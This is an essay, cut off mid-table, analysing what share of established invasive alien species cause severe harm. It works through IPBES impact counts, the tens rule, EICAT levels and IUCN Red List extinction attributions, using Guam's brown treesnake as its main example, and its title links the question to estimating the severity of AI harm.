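# How often established invasive species cause major harm, and what that suggests about the severity of AI harm

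## What counts as established, invasive and severely harmful

Biologists call a species alien when people have carried it outside its natural range, on purpose or by accident. A biological invasion occurs when an alien species settles and spreads in the new region. Most alien species that have settled somewhere have no documented record of harm. A small number have done a great deal of harm, including driving native animals to extinction, helping to deplete fish stocks and cutting off a whole island's electricity. The share of settled species that do this much harm matters to governments deciding what to stop at the border. It also bears on the severity term in estimates of AI risk, which is how much harm follows once the hazardous event has happened.

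The share of species that cause major harm depends on two choices. The first is the denominator, which can include every species that arrived, only those that settled, or only those that spread. The second is the harm threshold, the level of damage a species must cause to be counted in the numerator. Changing either one can alter the share tenfold, even though the facts about each species stay the same.

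### The stages of an invasion

The usual account of an invasion has four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues describe them in *Introducing Biological Invasions and the IPBES Thematic Assessment of Invasive Alien Species*, the opening chapter of a 2023 assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body that reviews the science of biodiversity. Barriers separate the stages, and a species that fails to cross one goes no further. The brown treesnake (*Boiga irregularis*) crossed all of them in its invasion of the Pacific island of Guam.

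Transport means crossing the geographic barrier, usually an ocean or a mountain range, that confines a species to its natural range. The treesnake is native to eastern Indonesia, New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and parts of Australia. Fritts and Rodda (1998), in *The Role of Introduced Species in the Degradation of Island Ecosystems*, trace its crossing to the salvage of war material after 1945. The American navy had a base on Manus, an island north of New Guinea, where it gathered vehicles and aircraft that had sat in the jungle since the battles. Some had snakes inside when they left for Guam.

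The next barrier is captivity or cultivation. A caged parrot or a nursery shrub has made the journey, but it counts as introduced only once it gets out. Stowaways don't face this barrier, so the treesnake only had to leave the cargo. Fritts and Rodda found evidence that it entered through one area, around Apra Harbor and the naval supply depots beside it.

Establishment is harder, because the newcomers must survive, breed and keep a population going for several generations. The number of individuals released is the most consistent correlate of success, according to Roy and colleagues, and small founding groups usually die out even where the habitat suits them. The treesnake population was an exception and grew despite its few founders and the inbreeding that followed. According to earlier genetic work cited in *Genomic structural variation rescues a classic biological invader from a population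 bottleneck* (Osborne, Foote and colleagues, 2026), the founders were ten snakes or fewer, all from Manus, that arrived sometime between 1942 and 1955. Osborne and colleagues sequenced nine of the descendants and found that on average 49% of the genome lay in stretches inherited as nearly identical copies from both parents, a sign of heavy inbreeding.

The snakes spread slowly outward from the harbour over about two decades, and Fritts and Rodda conclude that they had reached every part of Guam by about 1970. A visiting herpetologist caught one at the northern tip of the island in 1968, but people living there became aware of the snake only around 1982, when it had presumably become common. In 2020 a population was found on Cocos Island, just off Guam's southern shore. In *What is the brown treesnake?*, the US Geological Survey describes this population as the first to establish beyond Guam.

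Harm is separate from the four stages of invasion. It can start before establishment, since a pathogen can sicken its new hosts as soon as it arrives, as Jeschke and colleagues (2014) point out in *Defining the Impact of Non-Native Species*. Some established and widespread species, however, have negligible effects. Roy and colleagues also describe lags of decades between introduction, establishment and spread, so a species with no known harm today may just be early in its invasion. For example, a list of Guam's harmful species from 1960 would probably have left out the treesnake.

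### Two meanings of "invasive"

IPBES defines its terms as nested groups, each a subset of the one before. An alien species is one that is present in a region because of human action. This includes a species that spreads on its own from one region where it is alien into another, but not a native species that shifts its range because the climate warms, even if it causes dramatic changes where it arrives. Calling a species alien does not imply that it causes damage. *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, a 2026 paper on invasion management, treats the term as a label for a range that people have expanded.

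An alien species is established when its population has sustained itself without human help for long enough to live through the region's typical climatic extremes. IPBES's *Glossary* calls a species "casual" if it persists only because people keep introducing more of it. Livestock, crops and pets are counted only if they form wild populations.

IPBES counts an alien species as invasive if it has established, spread and had negative effects on local ecosystems or species. Many ecologists leave out the last condition. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (Pyšek et al., 2020) gives a definition of each kind. The first requires an established species to spread rapidly over substantial distances from where it arrived. The second, which the Convention on Biological Diversity and the World Trade Organization support, also requires damage to the economy, the environment or health. The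 International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) notes that policy texts commonly require harm, while scientific usage usually implies only wide and rapid spread.

A hundred invented species, all of them established, show how much turns on this.

| Invented group | Species | Invasive if spread is enough | Invasive in the IPBES sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread widely, documented harm | 8 | 8 | 8 |
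| Spread widely, no documented harm | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Stayed local, documented harm | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stayed local, no documented harm | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the 100 | | 30% | 8% |

Of these species, 30% are invasive under the spread-only definition and 8% under the IPBES definition. A reader who took the 30% to be the share that cause harm would overstate the true figure, ten species, by a factor of three. The mistake is easy to make with real data because many of the large datasets of alien species follow the spread-only definition, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge. *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science*, a 2024 attempt to order the field's hypotheses, drops the word "invasive" and uses separate terms for establishment and spread, and for impact. That is clearer, but the word is too common to avoid. Below, "invasive" has the IPBES sense except where a study's definition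 requires only spread.

Neither count includes the two species in the third row, which are harmful but confined to a small area. In practice, the IPBES tally seems to depend more on evidence of harm than on any test of spread. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) classes more than 3,500 of over 37,000 established species as invasive because studies show they have negative impacts.

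A species without documented harm may have been studied and found harmless, or it may never have been studied. A simple share of species with documented harm doesn't distinguish the two. Jeschke and colleagues write that nobody has quantitative information on the consequences of introduction for the vast majority of alien species, so the 90 invented species without documented harm would include both kinds. Bacher, Ryan-Colton and colleagues (2025) separate them in *Global Impacts Dataset of Invasive Alien Species (GIDIAS)*, the collection of impact records behind the IPBES assessment. They mark a record as neutral if a study looked for an effect and found none, and as a gap if they found no study.

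### Thresholds of harm

The lowest threshold is any negative effect. For effects on nature, this means that individuals of some native species grow less, breed less or die sooner, or that the species' numbers fall. *The EICAT+ framework enables classification of positive impacts of alien taxa* (Vimercati, Probert and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a negative effect, which is a measured decrease in something, from a harmful one, which is a change that people judge to be bad. Most counts treat the two as the same. At this threshold, an alien shrub that slows the growth of a native grass adds as much to the count as the brown treesnake.

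Local extinction, in which a native species disappears from one area but survives elsewhere, is a much stricter standard. By early 1998, only three of Guam's 13 native forest bird species still lived on the island. Fritts and Rodda attribute nine of the ten losses to the treesnake, one of them with a question mark. They attribute the tenth, the loss of the ground-nesting Micronesian megapode, to other causes.

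Global extinction is the loss of a species everywhere. The treesnake meets this threshold too, because one of the nine birds, the Guam flycatcher, lived nowhere else. The snake also eliminated the Guam rail from the wild on Guam, but people had taken some rails into captivity, so the species was not extinct when Fritts and Rodda wrote. Whether an invader causes a global extinction therefore depends on how widely the species it harms are distributed, and sometimes on whether anyone rescued the last of them, as well as on how destructive the invader is. An equally voracious snake on a continent, eating birds with ranges of a thousand kilometres, might never cause a global extinction.

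Ecologists use the Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (EICAT) to grade how much damage an alien species does. Blackburn and colleagues proposed it in *A Unified Classification of Alien Species* (2014), and IUCN adopted it as its standard in 2020. Its five categories are Minimal Concern (negligible effects on native individuals), Minor (individuals do worse but their population does not shrink), Moderate (a native population shrinks), Major (a native species dies out locally, but the loss is reversible) and Massive (the loss is irreversible). Each alien species is ranked by the worst effect recorded anywhere in its new range.

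An irreversible local extinction is enough to put a species in the top step, Massive, so the share of species ranked Massive will usually be larger than the share that have caused global extinctions. EICAT covers only effects on native wildlife, and IUCN stresses that it is not a risk assessment. A rank records what a species has done and is weak evidence of what it would do in a place it has not yet reached.

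The share of species that have done severe harm somewhere can overstate how often a single established population does severe harm where it lives. In the Black Sea, the sea walnut (*Mnemiopsis leidyi*), a comb jelly, ate so much of the zooplankton that anchovies feed on that it contributed to the collapse of the anchovy population. Roy and colleagues report that nothing similar happened in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea. A count of harmful species would include the sea walnut, even though it did this damage in only one of the four seas.

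Severe harm can also be defined by monetary cost. Treesnakes climb power lines and enter substations, and Fritts (2002), in *Economic costs of electrical system instability and power outages caused by snakes*, counted more than 1,600 resulting outages on Guam between 1978 and 1997. An island-wide outage lasting eight hours or more cost over $3 million in lost productivity. Outages cost more than $4.5 million a year over seven years, excluding repairs, damaged equipment and lost revenue. That is a heavy burden for an island of Guam's size but would be small in a national budget, and a study that counted only species costing a billion dollars would exclude the snake. There is no natural monetary cut-off, so researchers have to choose one. They also have to decide whether to include the cost of control as well as damage, and they can count only costs that have been estimated.

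### Shares of species that have already established

The chance that an established species does severe harm is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of one thing given that another has already happened. It is larger than the chance that a newly introduced species will both establish and do severe harm, because many introduced species never establish.

Suppose that the hundred invented species in the table were what remained of 1,000 introductions, and that three of the eight in the top row did severe harm. Then 3% of the established species did severe harm, but only 0.3% of the introduced ones. With the vertical bar standing for "given", and "severe harm" meaning severe harm by a species that has established:

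P(severe harm | introduced) = P(established | introduced) × P(severe harm | established) = 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003

A narrower denominator raises the percentage. The same three species are 10% of the 30 that spread, and 38% of the eight that are invasive in the IPBES sense. A newspaper could report that more than a third of invasive species do severe harm, and a journal that 3% of established alien species do, and both could be describing these hundred species. Both statements are correct as long as each specifies which group the percentage refers to.

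The shares in the following sections, whether of species that do any harm, cause extinctions or run up large costs, are all shares of species that have already established. Established populations can be found and counted, whereas failed introductions often leave no trace. Roy and colleagues cite the shortage of information on species that failed to establish as an obstacle to working out which species invade most readily. The shares therefore don't measure how likely a new arrival is to establish. Ten or fewer snakes in a shipment of war salvage, for example, presumably had poor odds of establishing, and the shares don't include those odds.

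## What share of established alien species do harm

The best-known estimate is that one in ten established alien species does harm. It comes from the tens rule, which the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out in 1996 and invasion biologists still cite widely.

### The tens rule

According to the tens rule, about one in ten species that people carry beyond their natural range gets into the wild, about one in ten of those becomes established, and about one in ten established species becomes a pest. By this rule, about one in a thousand transported species becomes a pest. Only the last of the three steps bears on the share of established species that do harm.

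Williamson allowed 5% to 20% at each of the three steps, so the share of transported species that become pests could range from one in 8,000 to one in 125. The evidence behind the rule was also narrow. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) reports that the original analysis focused on small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia.

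The definition of "pest" is another difficulty. In *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) count both established species that become pests and those that simply spread. So if a study finds that 10% of established species spread, that doesn't mean 10% do harm.

Jeschke and colleagues collected 74 published tests of the rule. They scored a success rate between 5% and 20% as support, a rate above 25% as evidence against, and anything else as undecided. Only 28% of the tests supported the rule. This result has limited bearing on harm, because 50 of the 74 tests were about whether introduced species establish, and only 17 were about whether established species spread or become pests. The scoring is also lopsided, because a rate of 1%, a tenth of what the rule predicts, would count as undecided rather than as evidence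 against it.

### Tests on vertebrates and plants

The tens rule is less accurate for vertebrates than for plants and invertebrates. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) covers freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between the two continents. People had introduced only about 5% of each continent's native species to the other. About half of the introduced species established, and about half of those spread. At these rates, about 25 of every 100 introduced species would spread, whereas the tens rule predicts one.

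This 50% is a rate of spread and not of harm, though wider spread gives a species more places in which to do damage.

Pfadenhauer and Bradley come closer to answering this question, because they define the invasion rate as the percentage of established species with negative impacts. They built a database of 9,501 established plants and 2,924 invasive ones, and compared rates across countries, continents, islands and climate zones. In environments with at least 2,000 recorded alien species, where the lists are presumably most complete, the rate ranged from 7.2% to 33.8%. It was higher on islands than on mainlands at every scale, and also higher in the tropics, which ecologists have often considered resistant to invasion.

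The average was 17% for countries and 25% for continents. A gap like this can appear when plants do harm in only some of the countries where they have established, because a larger area gives each species more chances to do harm somewhere in it. Suppose two neighbouring countries have the same 100 established plants, and 17 are harmful in each country, including nine that are harmful in both. Each country's rate is 17%, but 17 + 17 − 9 = 25 plants are harmful in at least one country, so the joint rate is 25%. Real countries also differ in which plants have established, which makes the arithmetic more complicated, but the same principle applies.

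The country figure is therefore a better guide to the odds of harm in a single country than a worldwide share like the ones IPBES gives.

Pfadenhauer and Bradley conclude that the tens rule is a poor general estimate for plants and is usually too low. But the country average of 17% would count as support for the rule under the scoring that Jeschke and colleagues used, and the continental average of 25% would count as undecided. Whether the data support the rule therefore depends on the size of the area as well as on the plants.

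### The IPBES count

About 3,500 of the 37,000 established alien species in the IPBES count are harmful, or about 9.5%. That is close to the tens rule's 10%, but the match is partly coincidence, because the overall figure averages groups with very different shares. Bacher, Galil and colleagues give the numbers for each group in *Impacts of invasive alien species on nature, nature's contributions to people*, the IPBES assessment's chapter on harm.

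| Group | Established species | Species with documented impacts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 19,365 | 1,061 | 5.5% |
| Invertebrates | 8,282 | 1,852 | 22.4% |
| Vertebrates | 3,242 | 461 | 14.2% |
| Microbes | 1,257 | 141 | 11.2% |
| All four groups | 32,146 | 3,515 | 10.9% |

Plants make up 60% of the established species in the table and have the lowest share of harmful species, so they pull the average down. If biologists had listed alien insects as thoroughly as alien plants, the overall figure would be different, but it is hard to know whether it would be higher or lower.

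The four groups add up to 32,146 established species, about 5,000 short of IPBES's headline figure of 37,000, probably because the group counts leave out some kinds of animal. Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Biological invasions*, updated the IPBES chapter that supplied the denominators. Their full database holds 37,591 established species, but their table of species by group adds up to 32,828 at most. The table's invertebrate rows cover insects, arachnids, molluscs and crustaceans, but not worms, jellyfish, sponges or sea squirts. Its vertebrate rows, at their upper values, add up to exactly 3,242, the number in the IPBES chapter. The IPBES percentages are therefore very probably based on an earlier version of the same table, and most of the missing species would belong to groups without a row.

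If that is right, the 22% for invertebrates is too high, because the impact records include animals of the missing kinds, which would be in the numerator but not in the denominator. The IPBES chapter mentions a tubeworm, a sea squirt, a jellyfish and a comb jelly (the sea walnut). If all 5,445 missing species were invertebrates, the invertebrate share would fall from 22.4% to 13.5%, slightly below the share for vertebrates. The share for all species would be 9.4%.

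The executive summary of the same chapter gives somewhat higher shares, at 7% for plants, 17% for vertebrates, 23% for invertebrates and 12% for microbes. Differences between databases would explain at least the vertebrate figure. Some databases use stricter criteria than others for counting a bird or mammal as established, so the vertebrate total in the table by Seebens and colleagues ranges from about 2,700 to 3,242. The same 461 species are 17% of the lower total and 14% of the higher one. Seebens and colleagues advise treating all such totals as estimates, and often as minimums.

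### What the harmful species have done

The numerator is also an imperfect measure of harm. IPBES counted a species if there was published direct evidence that it had affected a native species, changed an ecosystem property, changed what nature provides to people, or affected people's well-being. Ecosystem properties include soil chemistry and habitat structure, so a shrub that makes the soil more acidic can be counted even if nobody has established whether any native species is worse off.

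Roy and colleagues describe all of the 3,500 or so species as having negative impacts. The chapter by Bacher and colleagues supports the narrower claim that 1,623 alien species, or 4.3% of the 37,591 in the full database, have documented negative effects on native species. The chapter also documents positive effects on native species for 361 alien species, 280 of which have negative effects too. The cane toad (*Rhinella marina*), for instance, is among the species with the most records of harm, but it indirectly benefits some medium-sized native predators by reducing the numbers of their competitors and of the larger predators above them.

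Many of the other species are counted because they affect people. About 44% of the 3,515 affect what nature provides, such as food and timber, 29% affect people's quality of life, for example through their health or livelihoods, and some do both. The share of established alien species with any recorded effect on nature or people is 9.4%, and the share known to have harmed a native species is 4.3%.

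### How assessors gathered the records

To compile GIDIAS, the set of records behind the count, Bacher and colleagues had 114 assessors search for evidence in 16 languages between September 2019 and April 2021. Some searched by name for each species on a regional checklist of alien species. Others combined general terms, such as "alien" and "impact", with the name of a place or a group of organisms. Assessors also followed up references in the sources they found and took records from existing reviews. They accepted only directly observed effects, not those that had been predicted, extrapolated or modelled.

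This work produced 37 datasets. The team merged them, standardised the names and removed duplicates, which left 22,865 records for 3,353 species from over 6,700 sources. The IPBES chapter used an earlier version with 24,129 records for 3,515 species. The later cleaning presumably accounts for most of the difference.

Assessors who work through a checklist consider every alien species in the region and can record when no study of a species exists, but assessors who search for "impact" rarely come across a species that has none. Only 615 of the 22,865 records in GIDIAS are for species on a checklist for which an assessor found no impact. About 34,000 species have no recorded impact, so GIDIAS can't serve as a list of them.

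In the IPBES chapter, 71% of the impacts on nature were negative, about 13% were positive, and about 16% had no clear direction. The figure IPBES quotes most often, 85% negative, leaves out the impacts with no clear direction. 80% of the impacts on what nature provides to people were negative, as were about 85% of the impacts on quality of life.

These percentages are shares of records, not species. Each record describes one effect at one place and time. GIDIAS has about seven records per species on average, but a notorious invader can have dozens. The black rat, the domestic cat and the red imported fire ant are among the species with the most records of harm to nature, so they contribute heavily to the 71% even though they are only three of the 3,515 species.

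The share of neutral records would mean even less. The assessors did not search for studies that looked for an effect and found none, so Bacher and colleagues warn against using the neutral records in statistics. They also mark a record as neutral if a study found a change, such as in water chemistry, but could not link it to benefit or harm for any native species.

Researchers may also be less inclined to look for benefits than for damage. Reports of negative effects on nature go back to the start of the twentieth century, while reports of positive effects begin only in the 1970s. Alien species probably benefited native ones before then, but biologists had not thought to record it.

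### How many reach the top of the EICAT scale

Most of the harm in these records is well short of extinction. The most common effects on nature are changes to ecosystem properties, poorer growth or survival of native individuals, and declines in local populations. A species reaches the two highest EICAT levels, Major and Massive, only if it causes at least a local extinction. GIDIAS merges these two levels into one.

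The IPBES chapter links 218 alien species to local extinctions, which puts them on one of those two steps. They are 13% of the 1,623 species with documented harm to native species, but only 0.6% of all established species. The first percentage is more than twenty times the second because it excludes species with no record of harm to native wildlife.

The 0.6% figure is probably closer to complete than the 9.4% figure, because people are more likely to notice a native bird or fish disappearing from an island than a native grass growing more slowly. This is less true of small native invertebrates and microbes, which could die out in a valley without anyone having known they lived there.

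### A floor and a ceiling

Dividing the number of species with documented harm by the number of established species gives a lower bound on the true share, because it counts every unstudied species as harmless. Dividing by the number of studied species instead probably gives too high a figure, because researchers tend to study species that already look troublesome.

A little algebra shows why the truth should lie between them. Let h be the true share of established species that do harm. Let a be the chance that researchers have studied a given harmful species, and b the chance that they have studied a given harmless one. Suppose also that a study of a harmful species always finds the harm. Then:

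Documented share of established species = h × a

Harmful share of studied species = (h × a) / (h × a + (1 − h) × b)

The documented share is at most h, because a is at most 1. The harmful share of studied species is larger than h whenever a is larger than b, meaning that researchers are more likely to study harmful species than harmless ones.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 hypothetical species are harmful, and that researchers have studied half of the harmful ones and a tenth of the harmless ones. They have then studied 100 harmful and 80 harmless species. The documented share is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, which is half the true share of 20%. The harmful share of studied species is 100 out of 180, or 56%, which is nearly three times the true share.

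The lower bound on the share of established alien species is 9.4% for any recorded effect and 4.3% for harm to native species. The upper bound is nearly useless. About 1,700 species have at least one recorded effect on native species, positive or negative, and 95% of them have a negative one. That percentage can't be applied to all alien species, because assessors were looking for impacts and researchers seldom devote a paper to a species that has no effect.

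The documented share is a minimum, so it is more informative to consider how many harmful species are missing from the records. If researchers have documented half of the harmful species, the true share is about 19%; if they have documented a third, it is about 28%.

Pfadenhauer and Bradley count 2,924 invasive plants, while the IPBES chapter lists 1,061. If the larger number is right, the IPBES records cover only 36% of harmful plants, and the worldwide share of established plants that do harm is 15% (2,924 of the 19,365 in the IPBES table) rather than the 5.5% that IPBES reports. But the two teams must have applied different tests, so IPBES didn't necessarily overlook almost 1,900 harmful plants.

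From this evidence, it seems fair to estimate that 10% to 30% of established alien species, all groups combined, have any harmful effect on nature or people. The lower figure is better supported, although even it includes some species whose recorded effects nobody has shown to be harmful.

### Study effort

More research can raise or lower the documented share of harmful species. Impact studies can raise it by documenting harm from species already listed as established. Surveys that add newly established species to the list tend to lower it, because most of those species have no record of harm. The Czech Republic's unusually good list of alien plants grew from 1,378 in 2002 to 1,576 in 2022. If the same 100 plants had been harmful throughout, the harmful share would have fallen from 7.3% to 6.3% with no reduction in harm.

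The differences between groups may partly reflect how species get onto the lists. Botanists have long catalogued the plants that grow wild in a country, including many unremarkable escapes from gardens, which would help explain why plants have the lowest share. A harmless alien bacterium, by contrast, would almost certainly go unnoticed. Seebens and colleagues found only 38 established alien bacteria and protozoans worldwide, and most of the African records are of organisms that cause disease in people or plants. The 11% for microbes, most of which are fungi in these tables, is therefore a share of only those somebody had a reason to identify.

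The number of impact records also varies by region. The IPBES chapter has 8,163 from the Americas and 1,725 from Africa. Africa also has fewer recorded alien species, but that explains only part of the gap. With the higher species counts from Seebens and colleagues, the Americas have about 55 impact records per 100 established species and Africa has about 29. About 95% of the sources in the IPBES database are in English, even though the searches included other languages. The assessors found seven impact records from the open ocean and none from the deep sea.

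National lists can differ even more than regional ones. South Africa, the only African country with detailed information on the status of its alien plants, has 759, of which 374 (49%) are invasive. The island of La Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, has an estimated 2,000 or more, of which just over 100 (about 5%) are invasive. The compilers of the two lists probably used different standards, because it is hard to believe that an established plant is ten times as likely to do harm in South Africa, especially since Pfadenhauer and Bradley found higher rates on islands. Seebens and colleagues acknowledge that biologists have no agreed quantitative definition of either spread or negative impact.

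### Delays between arrival and harm

Even a perfect survey would miss harm that has not happened yet. According to Roy and colleagues, a species that has long been scarce can multiply when its surroundings change, for instance when a competitor disappears or an animal that can disperse its seeds arrives.

An early assessment can misjudge a species that seems useful before its harm appears. In the 1980s, forestry officials in Botswana planted mesquite (*Prosopis juliflora*), a thorny tree, and the San people at first welcomed it as a resource. By the 1990s, its spread was threatening animals and water sources and making it hard to move through the bush. The San have since worked to get rid of it.

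Harm can also occur long before anyone documents it. Smooth cordgrass (*Sporobolus alterniflorus*) may have reached the salt marshes of South America's Atlantic coast in the eighteenth or early nineteenth century. It changed the shape of the coast and the wildlife there, but biologists overlooked these effects for so long that the IPBES chapter calls it a "hidden invasion". Most of the records in the chapter date from after 2000, partly because invasions have increased and partly because more people study them.

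Because of both kinds of delay, the documented share underestimates how many of today's established species will eventually do harm. But biologists also record around 200 new alien species a year. Each one that establishes is added to the total at once, while any harm it does may not be counted for decades. The documented share could therefore stay at about 10% even as the number of harmful species grows among those that arrived long ago.

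## Extinctions attributed to alien species

Alien species have contributed to 60% of the recorded global extinctions of animals and plants, and were the only cause of 16%, according to Roy and colleagues. Of the extinctions in which alien species were a major cause, 90% happened on islands. At least 218 alien species have caused 1,215 documented local extinctions. Roy and colleagues grade each of these findings "established but incomplete", which is less confident than the "well established" they give to the general claim that alien species cause extinctions.

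The 60% is a share of extinctions, not the share of alien species that drive others extinct. The 218 species are about 0.6% of the 37,000 that have established.

### How assessors assign a cause

The global figures come from the IUCN Red List, a catalogue in which specialists grade species by their risk of extinction. For each species, the assessors record threats from a standard list of 12 categories, such as agriculture and "biological resource use", which includes hunting and logging. Alien species have their own code, separate from the codes for native pests and diseases of unknown origin, and assessors name the species responsible if they can.

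Assessors can list several threats for one species, and the codes don't show how much each contributed. If hunters had killed most of a flightless bird's population before rats reached its island, the extinction would count in full under both hunting and alien species. The shares of extinctions attributed to different threats therefore add up to more than 100%.

Bacher and colleagues found 327 species, either extinct or surviving only in captivity, for which the Red List mentions alien species as a cause. In 186 of these cases, alien species were a significant cause, meaning they led to a serious decline across most of the affected species' range. In the other 141, the role of alien species is unknown and probably minor. Red List assessors rely on published studies and expert opinion, and Bacher and colleagues warn that the literature often has little specific information about extinct species,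 especially those that disappeared before the 1950s.

*The IUCN Red List and invasive alien species* (Smith, 2020) used the 2016 edition of the list and limited its main comparison to groups in which IUCN had assessed every species. In other groups, assessors may have looked only at species they already thought were in trouble, or only at certain regions. The fully assessed groups contained 33,115 species, of which 291 were extinct or survived only in captivity. Alien species were among the listed threats for 165 of the 291 (56.7%), followed by biological resource use at 46.4% and agriculture at 22%. Alien species were the only listed threat for about 47 of the 291 (16%).

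### What the 60% is a share of

The IPBES chapter and the summary describe the 60% differently. In the chapter, Bacher and colleagues write that alien species were a significant factor in nearly 60% of extinctions, which may refer to 186 of their 327 species (57%). But all 327 extinctions involved an alien species, so this would be a share of the extinctions already linked to aliens, not of all extinctions. By coincidence, Smith's 165 out of 291 is also 57%. In the summary, the 60% is the share of extinctions to which alien species contributed, alone or alongside other causes, which is what Smith measured. This claim is roughly right for the groups Smith covered if the 60% is Smith's figure rounded up, but it misdescribes the figure if the 60% is 186 out of 327.

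Smith's figure also covers only extinctions in fully assessed groups, not all recorded extinctions. These groups include mammals, birds, amphibians, sharks, reef corals, freshwater crabs and conifers, but not land snails, most freshwater fish, most reptiles or any flowering plants. Counts that cover every extinct species on the Red List give different shares, as do counts that leave out species whose extinction has no known cause.

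| Extinct species counted | Number | Alien species among the causes | Alien species the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully assessed groups, 2016 edition | 291 | 165 (57%) | about 47 (16%) |
| All groups, 2017 edition | 935 | 300 (32%) | 126 (13%) |
| Those with any listed cause, 2017 edition | 474 | 300 (63%) | 126 (27%) |
| All groups, 2023 edition | 981 | 338 (34%) | 84 (9%) |

In the 2017 edition, assessors had listed no cause for 461 of the 935 species, so the share can be 32% or 63%, depending on how those species are handled. The lower figure is correct if alien species played no part in any of the unexplained extinctions. The higher one is correct if the unexplained extinctions resemble the explained ones. They may not, because assessors can readily suspect an alien species when they know that rats reached an island, but may have no evidence of why a beetle vanished from a continental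 forest.

The last row comes from Peh and Bird (2026), *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*. They attribute the remaining 66% of extinctions to factors unrelated to alien species, which is probably too strong. In the 2017 edition, 635 extinct species did not have alien species listed as a cause, but only 174 of those had another cause listed. The rest had no listed cause. If the 2023 edition is similar, most of the extinctions in Peh and Bird's 66% also have no listed cause.

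Peh and Bird also found fewer extinctions caused by alien species alone, 84 compared with 126 in the 2017 edition, even though the list had grown. They reviewed the records one by one and excluded species if the role of alien species was uncertain or only possible, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

Together, the counts suggest that alien species contributed to at least a third of recorded extinctions, and to more than half of those with an identified cause.

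### Why so many were on islands

The 90% is about 167 of the 186 extinctions in which alien species were a significant cause. Peh and Bird found 91% among the 84 extinctions that alien species caused alone.

This is partly because a species that lives on one island has a small population and nowhere else to go, so if it dies out there, it is extinct. Island animals have also often evolved with few predators. Birds that have never encountered rats or cats are especially vulnerable to them, according to Bacher and colleagues. The same reasoning applies to isolated lakes, rivers and mountain ranges, whose species can't easily move away either. Such barriers are rarer in the sea, where biologists have documented no global extinctions due to alien species, although they might have missed some.

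Islands could account for 90% of the extinctions even if nearly every alien species on them were harmless, so the figure doesn't measure how often an alien species on an island causes an extinction. A better comparison is the share of documented impacts that are local extinctions, which is 9.2% on islands and 4.0% elsewhere. By that measure, severe effects are about twice as common on islands, though these are shares of recorded impacts, not of species.

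### From extinctions to alien species

The Red List grades native species by their risk of extinction, whereas EICAT grades alien species by the damage they have done. *Comparing the IUCN's EICAT and Red List to improve assessments* (Van der Colff, Kumschick and colleagues, 2020) examines this difference. The 60% and 0.6% figures differ in the same way, because the first is the share of extinct native species that had an alien species among their threats, and the second is the share of established alien species that have eliminated a native species from at least one place.

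Neither figure can be used to estimate the other. In a hypothetical region with 1,000 established alien species, ten native species have gone extinct, six of them because of cats. Alien species were therefore involved in 60% of the extinctions, but only 0.1% of alien species caused any. If another 1,000 alien species establish and all are harmless garden shrubs, the 0.1% falls by half while the 60% stays the same. If the cats instead eliminate ten more native species, the 60% rises to 80% and the 0.1% doesn't change.

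To get from extinctions to the share of alien species responsible, one also has to know how many alien species have established and how many extinctions each culprit causes. If each extinction has one culprit, then:

Share of alien species that cause an extinction = extinctions caused by aliens / (extinctions per culprit × established alien species)

The IPBES data include 1,215 local extinctions, an average of 5.6 per species responsible, so about 0.6% of the 37,000 alien species caused at least one (1,215 / (5.6 × 37,000)). If a different species had caused each extinction, the share would be 3.3%. So the more the damage is concentrated in a few species, the less a large number of extinctions implies about the typical alien species.

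The two IPBES figures also use different harm thresholds, global extinctions for the 60% and local extinctions for the 0.6%. The share of established alien species linked to global extinctions is smaller still. Smith found 63 alien species that assessors had named as a threat to a species now extinct or surviving only in captivity. That is 0.17% of established alien species, or about one in 590. Bacher and colleagues count at least 44 alien species behind the 186 extinctions in which aliens were a significant cause. That is 0.12%, or about one in 840.

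A chart in IPBES's *Messages from the summary for policymakers* mislabels a share of extinctions as a share of alien species. It gives vertebrates as 50.9% of the alien species that cause local extinctions, but the chapter's table shows that 50.9% is the share of local extinctions that alien vertebrates caused, 619 out of 1,215. Invertebrates caused 394, plants 187 and microbes 15. If a typical alien vertebrate eliminates more native populations than a typical alien plant does, vertebrates are fewer than half of the 218 alien species that cause local extinctions.

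### Why 0.6% is a floor

The 0.6% is a minimum, like the documented share of harmful species. The 1,215 local extinctions involve only 255 native species, and the 37,000 established alien species have probably eliminated populations of many more. Biologists may not notice that a native species has disappeared, and when they do, they still have to connect the loss to a particular alien species.

The share would rise, however, only if more alien species were found to have caused extinctions. A reassessment of snail extinctions attributed at least 134 of them to one predator, the rosy wolfsnail (*Euglandina rosea*), which is three times the number that Smith found in the Red List. The extra extinctions greatly increase the harm attributed to the wolfsnail, but they don't change the number of alien species that have caused an extinction.

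Extinctions can also lag behind invasions, which is another reason to expect that more alien species will turn out to have caused them. A native species can survive for generations after an invasion has made its extinction inevitable, which ecologists call extinction debt. Peh and Bird suspect that the debt is largest for plants, because trees live a long time and seeds can lie dormant in the soil. Nearly 20% of North America's vascular plants are alien, and there is little or no evidence that they have driven any native species extinct. Alien plants may displace native ones without eliminating them, or the losses may be still to come. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since native plants have fewer seeds in the soil at sites invaded by acacias, and woodland herbs produce fewer seeds where an alien honeysuckle has spread. But such declines may not end in extinction, and nobody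 can estimate how long extinction would take.

The minimum could still be slightly too high if biologists have wrongly attributed extinctions to some of the 218 species. Bacher and colleagues write in one place that these species "have been associated with" local extinctions, and in another that they caused them. I don't expect wrong attributions to outnumber missed cases, because biologists have studied few alien species closely. But even if they have missed two such species for every one they have found, the true share would be below 2%.

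### The species responsible for most extinctions

Most alien species linked to extinctions are linked to only a few, while rats and cats are linked to dozens. Smith used the whole 2016 Red List to count how many native species each alien species threatened or had helped to eliminate.

| Alien species | Extinct species linked to it | Threatened species linked to it |
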